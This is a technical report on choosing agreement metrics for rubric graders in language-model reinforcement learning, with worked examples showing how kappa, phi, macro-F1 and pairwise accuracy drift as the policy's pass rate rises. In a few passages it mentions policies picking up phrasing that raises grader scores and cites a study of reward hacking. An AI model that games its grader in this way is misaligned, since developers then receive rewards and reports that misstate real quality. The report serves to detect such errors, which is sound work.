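# Choosing an agreement metric for reward graders when the policy's pass rate rises

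## How a rubric grader is checked against experts during training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is the policy, and a copy saved during training is a checkpoint. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an answer key or a test suite. Medical advice and research reports have no answer key, so developers write a rubric instead, a list of pass/fail requirements called criteria. A grader, usually a second language model, decides whether each response meets each criterion.

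The grader sets the reward, so its mistakes affect what the policy learns. Developers therefore compare a sample of its verdicts with those of human experts and summarize the comparison with an agreement metric, such as the percentage of verdicts that match. Choosing the metric is hard because many of the usual ones change as the policy improves during training, even if the grader marks exactly as it did before.

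### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and every criterion a weight. The grader returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the reward is the weighted share of passes:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfall criteria concern faults, but Gunjal and colleagues worded them positively (the response *avoids* misinformation) so that a pass always raises the reward.

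*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also gives a weighted sum of criterion scores as the general form of rubric rewards, though the details vary. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so a response loses reward when it meets a criterion that describes a fault. Because meeting a criterion can either raise or lower the reward, "pass" will always mean the outcome that earns reward.

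Some rubric methods don't produce a separate verdict for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which did better than the weighted sum in their experiments. An overall score can't be compared with an expert's judgment criterion by criterion, so the rest of this section covers graders that return a verdict on each one.

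Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The response should say when to seek urgent care (essential, 1.0), give the right interval between doses (important, 0.7), mention fluids (optional, 0.3) and avoid recommending aspirin (pitfall, 0.9). A response that meets every criterion except fluids earns 2.6 out of a total weight of 2.9, for a score of 0.90.

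### From a reward to an update

That 0.90 means nothing until the algorithm compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each:

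$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. A response with a reward of 0.90 becomes less likely if the rest of its group earned 1.00. If every response in the group has the same reward, none is above the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

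The table shows four responses to the fever question, first with correct verdicts and then with one mistake, where the grader credits response B with advice on urgent care that it doesn't contain.

| Response | What it really lacks | Reward, correct verdicts | Advantage | Reward, one false pass | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fluids | 0.90 | +0.68 | 0.90 | +0.28 |
| B | urgent care | 0.66 | −0.38 | 1.00 | +0.71 |
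| C | nothing | 1.00 | +1.14 | 1.00 | +0.71 |
| D | urgent care, dose interval | 0.41 | −1.44 | 0.41 | −1.71 |

One wrong verdict out of sixteen makes the update encourage B as strongly as C, the only complete answer, instead of discouraging it. It also cuts A's advantage by more than half, although the grader marked A correctly.

### Collecting expert verdicts

To find out how often such mistakes happen, developers sample pairs of one response and one criterion to check it against. Experts mark each pair as a pass or a fail without seeing the grader's verdict. The grader judges the same pairs, and the developers compare the two sets of verdicts.

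Good labels take a lot of work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,458 pairs from long research reports and the logs of coding agents. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 person-hours, even after they had removed roughly 6 percent of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Labellers would probably disagree more often on a rubric in live use that hadn't been filtered this way.

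In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a study that involved no training, three senior physicians judged each criterion without seeing one another's judgments or the automated grader's. The grader had to agree with the reference labels about as well as the physicians did. Because unmet criteria outnumbered met ones, the researchers chose macro-F1 as their main measure, which scores the two classes separately and averages the results.

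Because expert time is expensive, researchers often use stronger language models instead. Plesner and colleagues used three frontier models as references and had two people spot-check 50 of one model's verdicts; neither found an error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models, whose members reached a macro-F1 of about 80 percent against human graders in medicine and science. Plesner and colleagues describe both people and models as approximations to an "oracle", or ideal grader.

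For now, we treat the expert label as correct, so any disagreement counts as a grader error. Experts do make mistakes, which distort the measured error rates, but the basic quantities are easier to understand if we ignore those mistakes at first.

### The two-by-two table

The grader and the expert each give a verdict of pass or fail, so their verdicts can be compared in a table with four cells. The numbers below are for an invented grader, called the running grader, used as the example throughout. It has judged 1,000 response–criterion pairs, half of which truly pass.

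| | Truly passes | Truly fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 475 true passes | 100 false passes | 575 |
| Grader fails it | 25 false fails | 400 true fails | 425 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A false pass is a pass verdict on something that should fail, like the urgent-care verdict on response B. A false fail is a fail verdict on something that should pass.

The pass rate, which statisticians call prevalence, is the share of pairs that truly pass. From the expert's column totals, it is 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent. The grader's row total gives 57.5 percent because this grader wrongly passes more pairs than it wrongly fails. A developer who watches only the reward during training sees something like the grader's figure.

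The remaining definitions each stay inside one column:

- The true-pass rate (TPR) is the share of truly passing pairs that the grader passes: 475/500 = 0.95.
- The false-fail rate is the rest of that column: 25/500 = 0.05, or 1 − TPR.
- The true-fail rate (TNR, from the older name "true-negative rate") is the share of truly failing pairs that the grader fails: 400/500 = 0.80.
- The false-pass rate is the rest of that column: 100/500 = 0.20, or 1 − TNR.

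Two common summaries weight the columns equally. Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR, here 0.875. Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.75. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that passes everything.

Papers can use the same terms for different fractions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, defines the false-positive rate as above, as the share of truly failing responses that the grader passes. Mahmoud and colleagues report "FP%" and "FN%" columns that, together with percent agreement, add up to 100, so these are shares of all verdicts. For GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, they report 82.9 percent agreement, 10.3 percent false passes and 6.8 percent false fails. Counted this way, the running example's grader has 10 percent false passes, half its false-pass rate. Converting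 one figure into the other requires the pass rate, which papers often leave out. Some papers also reverse the labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) counts a defect as the "positive" finding, so its true-positive rate is the share of defects the grader catches, which this report calls TNR.

The grader in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 87.5 percent, which is about as good as real graders. Peng and colleagues tested 18 language models as graders. Excluding one weak model, balanced accuracy ranged from 85.6 to 94.7 percent on research reports and from 70.8 to 89.4 percent on coding logs. The example grader's leniency is also typical, as Gupta and Joshi conclude that graders built on language models tend to err towards accepting. They cite one that passed 33.6 percent of incorrect mathematics answers and failed 16.2 percent of correct ones. They also cite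 an exception, a reward model that passed only 2.0 percent of incorrect answers and failed 39.2 percent of correct ones.

### Repeating the check on later checkpoints

A table like this shows how the grader performed on one batch of responses, usually from the policy before training or early in the run. After a few hundred more updates, the policy's responses are different. They may be longer or contain phrasing that happens to raise the grader's scores. The old expert labels are for responses the policy no longer produces, so a new check needs a new sample and new labels.

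*DeepSeekMath* warned early on that an old reward model may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy, and its remedy was to keep training the reward model on fresh samples. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the general effect "judge drift", in which a fixed grader loses agreement with human evaluation because the stream of cases changes. Yet according to Gupta and Joshi, almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and Plesner and colleagues concede that their agreement figures do not describe the errors a grader makes as the policy changes.

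The direct evidence is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart and examined the criteria that the grader had newly credited at the later one. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical prompts, the share of these new credits that the reference panel unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent over the run. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A developer who checked the weaker grader only at the start would have missed the rise. The rise does not by itself show that the grader became more lenient, because if the policy runs out of genuine improvements, false passes will make up a growing share of new credits even at a constant false-pass rate.

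New labels from outside the training loop, such as an expert's, avoid the circularity of retraining a grader on its own labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested such retraining with image generators. The correlation between a frozen grader's scores and those of an external panel fell sharply as the policy moved away from its starting point. Retraining the grader at intervals on its own labels raised the correlation briefly each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

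Each repeat of the check produces a new two-by-two table, which can differ from the old one because the policy changed or because the grader did. The column totals depend on the policy. As it improves, pairs move from the "truly fails" column to the "truly passes" column. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' analyses, responses satisfied 27.6 percent of the criteria that call for particular content before training and 42.5 percent after it. The split between right and wrong verdicts within each column is supposed to depend only on the grader. If the number of true fails halves and the running grader marks as before, its false passes also halve. Jarmak points out that accuracy shifts with the mix of classes, while rates computed within one class do not. Most agreement metrics, including Cohen's kappa, correlation and pairwise accuracy, combine the pass rate with the error rates, each by its own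 formula. When such a metric drops between two checkpoints, the grader may be marking worse, or the policy may have improved.

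## How each metric moves when only the pass rate changes

Suppose the grader in the running example keeps its TPR of 0.95 and its TNR of 0.80 while training raises the policy's true pass rate, π, from 50 percent to 80, then 95, then 99. Real graders may not stay this constant, but under this assumption any change in a metric must come from the change in π.

Each cell of the two-by-two table is then a fixed rate multiplied by the size of its column. True passes make up a share π·TPR of all pairs, and false fails make up π(1 − TPR). True fails make up (1 − π)·TNR, and false passes (1 − π)(1 − TNR). Adding the two kinds of pass verdict gives the grader's own pass rate, q:

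$$q = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{TNR})$$

The running grader passes a fraction q = 0.20 + 0.75π of pairs, where π is the true pass rate. The slope is Youden's J, so, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out, the measured difference in pass rate between two models is J times the true difference. The running grader overstates true pass rates below 80 percent and understates those above. When 99 percent of pairs truly pass, it passes only 94 percent.

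All the metrics below follow from π, TPR and TNR.

| Metric for the unchanged running grader | π = 50% | π = 80% | π = 95% | π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's own pass rate, q | 0.575 | 0.800 | 0.913 | 0.943 |
| Raw agreement | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.949 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Correlation (phi) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
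| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise accuracy, one criterion, matching ties count as agreement | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise accuracy, one criterion, truly different pairs only, a grader tie is a miss | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Pairwise accuracy, one criterion, truly different pairs only, a grader tie earns half credit | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Pairwise accuracy, summed scores, very long rubric (approximate) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

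When half the pairs pass, the choice of metric hardly affects which of two graders looks better. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 hypothetical classifiers on cases that were half positive. Raw accuracy ranked them almost exactly as J, kappa and phi did, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. When the share of positives also varied, across 9,261 combinations, those correlations dropped to between 0.81 and 0.86.

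### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the expert's:

$$\text{agreement} = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TNR}$$

Raw agreement is the average of the grader's TPR (0.95) and TNR (0.80), weighted by the shares of true passes and true fails. As true fails become rare, agreement approaches the TPR. When the pass rate π rises from 50 to 99 percent, agreement rises by more than seven points, even though the grader's TPR and TNR stay the same.

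For a strict grader, agreement falls instead as the pass rate rises. With the two rates swapped, so that TPR is 0.80 and TNR is 0.95, agreement falls from 0.875 to 0.830, 0.808 and 0.802. The strict reward model that Gupta and Joshi cite would drop from 79 percent agreement to 63 percent as the pass rate rose from 50 to 95 percent.

Grunau and Linn (2018) give a medical example of the same fall in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*. They consider the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which detects 21 percent of cancers and clears 91 percent of men without cancer. They take the prevalence of cancer as 40 percent at age 50 and 80 percent at age 70, which makes the test's accuracy 63 percent in the younger men and 35 percent in the older, and they conclude that the test is significantly less effective in older men. Both figures correctly give how often the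 test will be right in each group. But the calculation uses the same detection and clearance rates at both ages, so it can't show that the test itself works less well at 70.

High agreement also becomes easy to get. A grader that passes everything agrees with the expert on a share π of pairs, which is more often than the running grader does once π exceeds about 94 percent. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example whose numbers happen to match the running grader at a 99 percent pass rate, if fails are treated as the positive class. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are positive. A screening model finds 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.949, compared with 0.990 for a rule that never flags anything.

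### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is meant to deal with that problem. It starts from the agreement two raters would reach by chance, if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts without looking at the responses. Chance agreement is $p_e = \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q)$, and kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that could be gained above chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

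*Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) rewrites this in terms of the four cells, with twice the difference between their diagonal products (true passes × true fails, minus false passes × false fails) on top. Substituting the expressions for the cells turns that difference into π(1 − π)J, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)J}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)q}$$

1 − κ is the grader's actual disagreement with the expert divided by the disagreement expected by chance. At a pass rate of π = 50 percent, the grader in the running example disagrees with the expert on 12.5 percent of pairs, and chance disagreement is 50 percent, so the ratio is 0.25 and kappa is 0.75. At 99 percent, the grader disagrees on 5.2 percent of pairs, but chance disagreement falls to 6.6 percent, so the ratio rises to 0.78 and kappa drops to 0.22.

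Kappa rises and then falls as the pass rate increases. For the running grader, it peaks at 0.77 when two thirds of pairs pass, and is 0.75 at both 50 and 80 percent. Over the rise in pass rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, the running grader's kappa would increase from 0.65 to 0.73. A developer could easily mistake this increase for an improvement in the grader.

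The strict grader's kappa starts at the same 0.75 but drops sooner, to 0.59 at π = 80 percent and 0.27 at 95 percent. Greater accuracy doesn't prevent the fall. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, plotted several coefficients against prevalence for four fixed pairs of sensitivity and specificity. Prevalence affected every coefficient even for the best pair, with both at 95 percent, though it affected some, such as AC1, less than kappa. By the formula above, a rater with that accuracy has a kappa of 0.90 when half the cases are positive, 0.63 when 95 percent are, and 0.26 when 99 percent are.

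These results hold TPR and TNR fixed, whereas the kappa "paradox" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990 concerns tables with the same raw agreement. Baygin and colleagues show two such tables, both with 85 percent agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the balanced table and 0.32 in the one where positives dominate. If one rater is the expert, the other catches 45 of 54 true fails in the balanced table but only 5 of 15 in the skewed one. So although Baygin and colleagues comment that the lower kappa does not indicate worse raters, a grader whose kappa falls while agreement stays level may have become worse at spotting fails.

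### Correlation, and why the metrics fall

Some developers report the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the expert's. With passes coded as 1 and fails as 0, the ordinary Pearson correlation is called phi, or the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\varphi = J\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The quantity π(1 − π) is the variance of the expert's labels and q(1 − q) is the variance of the grader's verdicts. Splitting the grader's variance into two parts explains most of the table:

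$$q(1-q) = \underbrace{J^2\,\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{follows the true labels}} + \underbrace{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TNR}(1-\mathrm{TNR})}_{\text{error}}$$

The variance of the grader's verdicts has two parts. One comes from the difference between responses that truly pass and those that truly fail, and the other comes from the grader's mistakes among responses that deserve the same verdict. As π rises from 50 to 99 percent, the first part falls from 0.141 to 0.006 because nearly every response now truly passes. The error part falls only from 0.104 to 0.049 because the grader still wrongly fails 5 percent of good responses, and there are more of them. Phi squared is the first part's share of the total variance, and it drops from 58 percent to 10 percent.

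At a 99 percent pass rate, ten of 1,000 pairs should fail. The grader correctly fails eight of them and wrongly fails about 50 of the others, so 14 percent of its fail verdicts are right. At a 50 percent pass rate, with the same error rates, 94 percent are right.

Phi and kappa barely change between pass rates of 50 and 80 percent because this grader makes most of its mistakes on true fails. As fails become less common, the variation in its verdicts due to error shrinks by about a third, nearly as fast as the variation that follows the labels. Above 80 percent, most errors are false fails, which don't become rarer as the policy improves.

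### Macro-F1

F1 for a class combines two shares, how many of the grader's verdicts for that class are right and how many of its true members the grader finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 for passes and F1 for fails:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{2\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi + q} + \frac{2(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TNR}}{(1-\pi)+(1-q)}\right]$$

*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with a rubric grader, uses macro-F1 for much the same reason as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Depending on the model's quality, most criteria may be met or most may be unmet, and either imbalance can make accuracy misleading.

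Macro F1 gives passes and fails equal weight, which keeps the more common class from dominating the score. It still depends on the pass rate π, because each class's F1 includes precision, the share of that class's verdicts that are correct. As π rises from 50 to 80, 95 and 99 percent, F1 for fails drops from 0.86 to 0.80, 0.58 and 0.24 for the grader in the running example, because a growing share of its fail verdicts are wrong. Its F1 for passes rises from 0.88 to 0.97 over the same range. This rise initially offsets the drop for fails, so macro F1 barely changes between 50 and 80 percent (0.874 and 0.875), then falls to 0.78 and 0.61. A fixed pass mark such as 0.80 would therefore accept the grader at 50 percent and reject it at 95. Comparing the grader with physicians on the same responses, as both benchmarks do, avoids part of this problem, because the change in mix affects the physicians'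 scores too.

Youden's J and balanced accuracy contain no π, so they stay at 0.75 and 0.875 throughout.

### Pairwise accuracy on one criterion

Reinforcement learning compares responses with one another, so a natural check is whether the grader orders two responses as the expert does. On a single pass/fail criterion, though, most pairs are tied. The chance that two randomly drawn responses both truly pass or both truly fail is 50% at π = 50%, 68% at π = 80%, and over 90% at π = 95%. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends heavily on how ties are handled.

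Researchers who evaluate machine translation have argued over this for years. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list the changing versions of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, that one annual competition used from 2010 onwards. They recommend instead counting every pair and giving credit when the automatic score and the human score are both tied. Under this rule the running grader's pairwise accuracy is

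$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{TNR} + \pi^2\left[\mathrm{TPR}^2+(1-\mathrm{TPR})^2\right] + (1-\pi)^2\left[\mathrm{TNR}^2+(1-\mathrm{TNR})^2\right]$$

The first term covers pairs that truly differ, where the grader must judge both responses correctly. The other two cover true ties, where it only has to give both responses the same verdict, even a wrong one. The total rises from 0.78 to 0.90, mainly because most pairs come to consist of two good responses, and the grader in the running example usually passes both. For the strict grader, the total falls from 0.78 to 0.69 at π = 95 percent.

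Another rule ignores pairs that the expert ties and counts a tie by the grader as a miss. Accuracy is then TPR × TNR, or 0.76 at every pass rate for the grader in the running example. A more lenient rule ignores the same pairs but gives the grader half credit for a tie. Baygin and colleagues treat ties this way when they calculate the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. With pass/fail verdicts, this area is (TPR + TNR)/2, which is balanced accuracy, so the same grader gets 0.875 at every pass rate.

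The competition's versions of tau include both of these rules, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and another that drops the grader's ties. Dropping ties would give the grader in the running example 0.987, because it rarely reverses a pair. A reversal requires passing the bad response and failing the good one, which happens in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 percent of pairs with one good and one bad response.

Deutsch and colleagues object that ignoring human ties discards information about quality. In their English–German data, 53 percent of pairs were tied and in 40 percent neither translation contained an error, and they expect ties to become more common as translation systems improve. Ties would also become more common as a policy improves in training. Their rule needs an extra step that creates ties in finely graded scores so that these scores aren't at a disadvantage. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*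 (2025) reports evidence that such adjustments are unreliable.

### Pairwise accuracy on summed scores

The policy's reward is usually a sum over many criteria, and sums tie less often than scores on a single criterion. Suppose a rubric has many independent, equally weighted criteria with the same pass rate. The covariance between the grader's total and the expert's total then grows in proportion to the number of criteria, as do both variances, so the correlation between the totals equals the phi for a single criterion. With enough criteria, the totals closely follow a bell curve.

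For such totals, pairwise accuracy follows from phi by a result called Greiner's relation. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) states it as a conversion from Pearson's correlation to Kendall's tau, and rescaling tau to run from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\varphi}{3.1416}$$

The constant is the number pi, written out because π already stands for the pass rate. The proof in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) uses the angle δ whose cosine is the correlation. If the expert's and the grader's scores are pictured as two directions separated by δ, the difference between two random responses is an arrow pointing in a random direction, and the expert and the grader disagree about which response scores higher with probability δ/180°. At π = 50 percent the angle is about 41°, so they agree on 77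 percent of pairs. At 95 percent the angle widens to 55° and they agree on 70 percent.

For the same grader and the same change in the policy, pairwise accuracy rises or stays level on a single criterion but falls on the sum of many. In a long rubric, the grader's errors on all the other criteria also affect the comparison. For example, if one response meets all 20 criteria in a rubric and another actually misses one, the grader will probably notice the omission, but it will also make about two false fails across the two responses. It scores the complete response higher 58 percent of the time, ties the two 24 percent of the time, and scores the worse one higher 18 percent of the time. When the policy was weaker, two responses typically differed by several criteria, so the same sort of errors reversed fewer pairs.

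Rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, are too short for the formula to be accurate at high pass rates. With 20 criteria and π = 95 percent, a response has one true fail on average, and 31 percent of pairs tie on the expert's total. If we count only pairs whose expert totals differ, and give half credit when the grader ties them, accuracy for a 20-criterion rubric falls from about 0.81 at π = 50 percent to 0.76 at 95 percent and 0.72 at 99 percent. This fall is smaller than the one in the table. It would probably be smaller still if criteria passed and failed together, because good and bad responses would then remain further apart.

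### The same movements in real grading data

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a language model to grade university chemistry answers that people had marked against 27 pass/fail criteria. On a question about light absorption, where students met 46 percent of criteria on average, the grader matched the human marks 73.7 percent of the time. On the easiest question, where students met 85 percent, it matched 86.2 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.49 on both questions. The reported figures imply that chance agreement was 48 percent on the harder question and 73 percent on the easier one, which offsets the higher raw agreement.

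When few answers fail, a single answer can also change kappa a lot. On each of two criteria from the easiest question, the grader matched the human on 27 of 29 answers, but kappa was 0.47 on the first and exactly 0 on the second. Working back from those values, the human and the grader both marked one answer as a fail on the first criterion, and they had no such shared fail on the second.

Kappa also depends on whether developers pool the criteria before calculating it. If half the criteria have a 60 percent pass rate and the other half are always met, the pooled pass rate is 80 percent and the kappa of the grader in the running example is 0.75. Calculated separately, kappa is 0.77 for each criterion in the first half and 0 for each in the second, an average of 0.38. When a policy masters some criteria completely, the average of per-criterion kappas can therefore fall while the pooled kappa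 hardly changes.

In real data, the pass rate seldom changes alone. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two language-model graders with each other on reports from three research systems. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the highest-scoring one, and they suggest that the best system may be the hardest to evaluate consistently. Chance agreement was higher for the best system than for the weakest (59 percent against 51), but raw agreement was lower (75.4 percent against 82.9). If the graders had agreed as often on the best system's reports as on the weakest's, kappa for the best system would have been about 0.58. Higher chance agreement therefore accounts for roughly 0.07 of the 0.26 difference in kappa, and the extra disagreement accounts for the rest.

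## Whether to keep kappa or replace it with a coefficient less sensitive to prevalence

As the pass rate rises from 50 to 99 percent, the running grader's kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.22, even though the grader marks exactly as before. Statisticians have argued since 1990 about whether an agreement coefficient should fall this way, usually considering pairs of doctors in which neither is the reference for the other. Critics of kappa regard the fall as a defect and have designed coefficients to avoid it. Kappa's defenders consider the fall correct, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are rating.

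### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). They illustrated each with two tables of 100 cases that have the same rate of agreement between raters. The numbers below are theirs, with "pass" and "fail" in place of a diagnosis.

| Table | Both pass | Only rater 1 passes | Only rater 2 passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
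|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Skewed | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Similar pass rates | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Different pass rates | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The first paradox concerns the balanced and skewed tables. In the skewed table the raters pass 90 and 85 cases, so they would agree on 78 percent by chance, compared with 50 percent in the balanced table. They agree on 85 percent, only 7 of the possible 22 points above chance, so kappa is 0.32.

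The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters' pass rates differ more. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases, their kappa is 0.13 when they pass 60 and 70 cases, and 0.26 when they pass 60 and 30. The larger difference in pass rates lowers chance agreement from 54 to 46 percent, which raises kappa. This seems backwards, since a large difference in pass rates is itself a kind of disagreement.

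Hoehler (2000), in *Bias and prevalence effects on kappa viewed in terms of sensitivity and specificity*, argued that neither result looks paradoxical if we treat one rater as a predictor of the other. If rater 2 is the expert, Youden's J is 0.70 in the balanced table but only 0.27 in the skewed one, where rater 1 misses most of the fails. In the second paradox, J is 0.14 when the pass rates are similar and 0.33 when they differ. In both comparisons, kappa is higher where rater 1's verdicts are more informative about rater 2's.

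That answers the paradoxes as Feinstein and Cicchetti posed them, but only part of the objection to kappa. In their tables, J changes along with kappa, whereas the grader in the running example keeps a J of 0.75 while its kappa falls. A defence of kappa has to justify that fall too.

### The case for keeping kappa

At a 95 percent pass rate, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert slightly more often than the running grader does, although the policy can learn nothing from its identical rewards. Its kappa is 0 because its 95 percent agreement with the expert is the same as the agreement expected by chance. A grader that passes a random 95 percent of responses also has an expected kappa of 0. For any given pair of pass rates, kappa is proportional to J, so it is 0 whenever the verdicts are unrelated to the expert's labels.

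Vach's 2005 paper, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, defends the rest of kappa's behaviour. Kappa has to change with the raters' pass rates because chance agreement depends on them. At a 95 percent pass rate, chance agreement for the grader in the running example is 87.1 percent. The grader could exceed that by at most 12.9 points and exceeds it by 7.1, so kappa is 0.55. A coefficient that stayed at 0.75 would be measuring something other than the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the grader achieves.

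Kraemer had already given kappa a more formal justification in *Ramifications of a population model for κ as a coefficient of reliability* (1979). Suppose each case $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of receiving a pass verdict, and $P$ is the average of these probabilities. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{P(1-P)}$$

Kappa divides the variation between cases by the total variation in verdicts, so it is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between cases. Psychologists define the reliability of a test the same way, and that reliability depends on who takes the test. An exam that separates students well across a whole school may hardly separate those in the top class, where the differences are smaller and luck accounts for more of the variation in scores.

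This version of kappa compares two raters of the same kind, such as two independent runs of one grader. For the running grader, $p_i$ is 0.95 if the response truly passes and 0.20 if it truly fails. If the two runs' errors are independent, kappa between the runs equals the square of phi from the previous section. Kappa is then 0.58 at a 50 percent pass rate, 0.33 at 95 percent and 0.10 at 99 percent. This drop matters to a developer who wants to know how much to trust the verdicts on the current policy's responses.

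*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty and derives how much each verdict reveals about a response's overall quality. By its formula, a criterion that a response has a 95 percent chance of passing provides about 35 percent as much information as one with even odds, and a criterion with a 99 percent chance provides 11 percent as much, if the criteria discriminate equally well. The paper uses the formula to choose which criteria to grade, and the formula doesn't involve an expert, but it supports Kraemer's point that verdicts become less informative when almost everything passes.

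Researchers who test language models as graders still often choose kappa because they think it handles class imbalance well. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, checked chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis against seven yes/no criteria. They expected mostly "no" verdicts and preferred kappa to F1 because they considered kappa robust to class imbalance. Over 448 verdicts, kappa between each of three models and the human consensus was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, compared with 0.80 between the two human raters.

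Kappa is robust in that a model can't score well by always answering "no", but it changes with the balance of passes and fails, which makes fixed thresholds risky. Reese and colleagues use a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". On this scale, the running example's grader would have substantial agreement at an 80 percent pass rate, moderate at 95 percent and fair at 99 percent.

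### The "kappa deflation" study

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent study to recommend kappa. It compares 21 language models with human labels on three benchmarks, where the models mostly had to pick the better of two responses. The difference between exact agreement and kappa, which the paper calls "kappa deflation", averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. The paper recommends reporting both numbers, with the chance-corrected one as the main result.

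The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest exact agreement, 96.4 percent against 95.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher kappa, 0.875 against 0.841.

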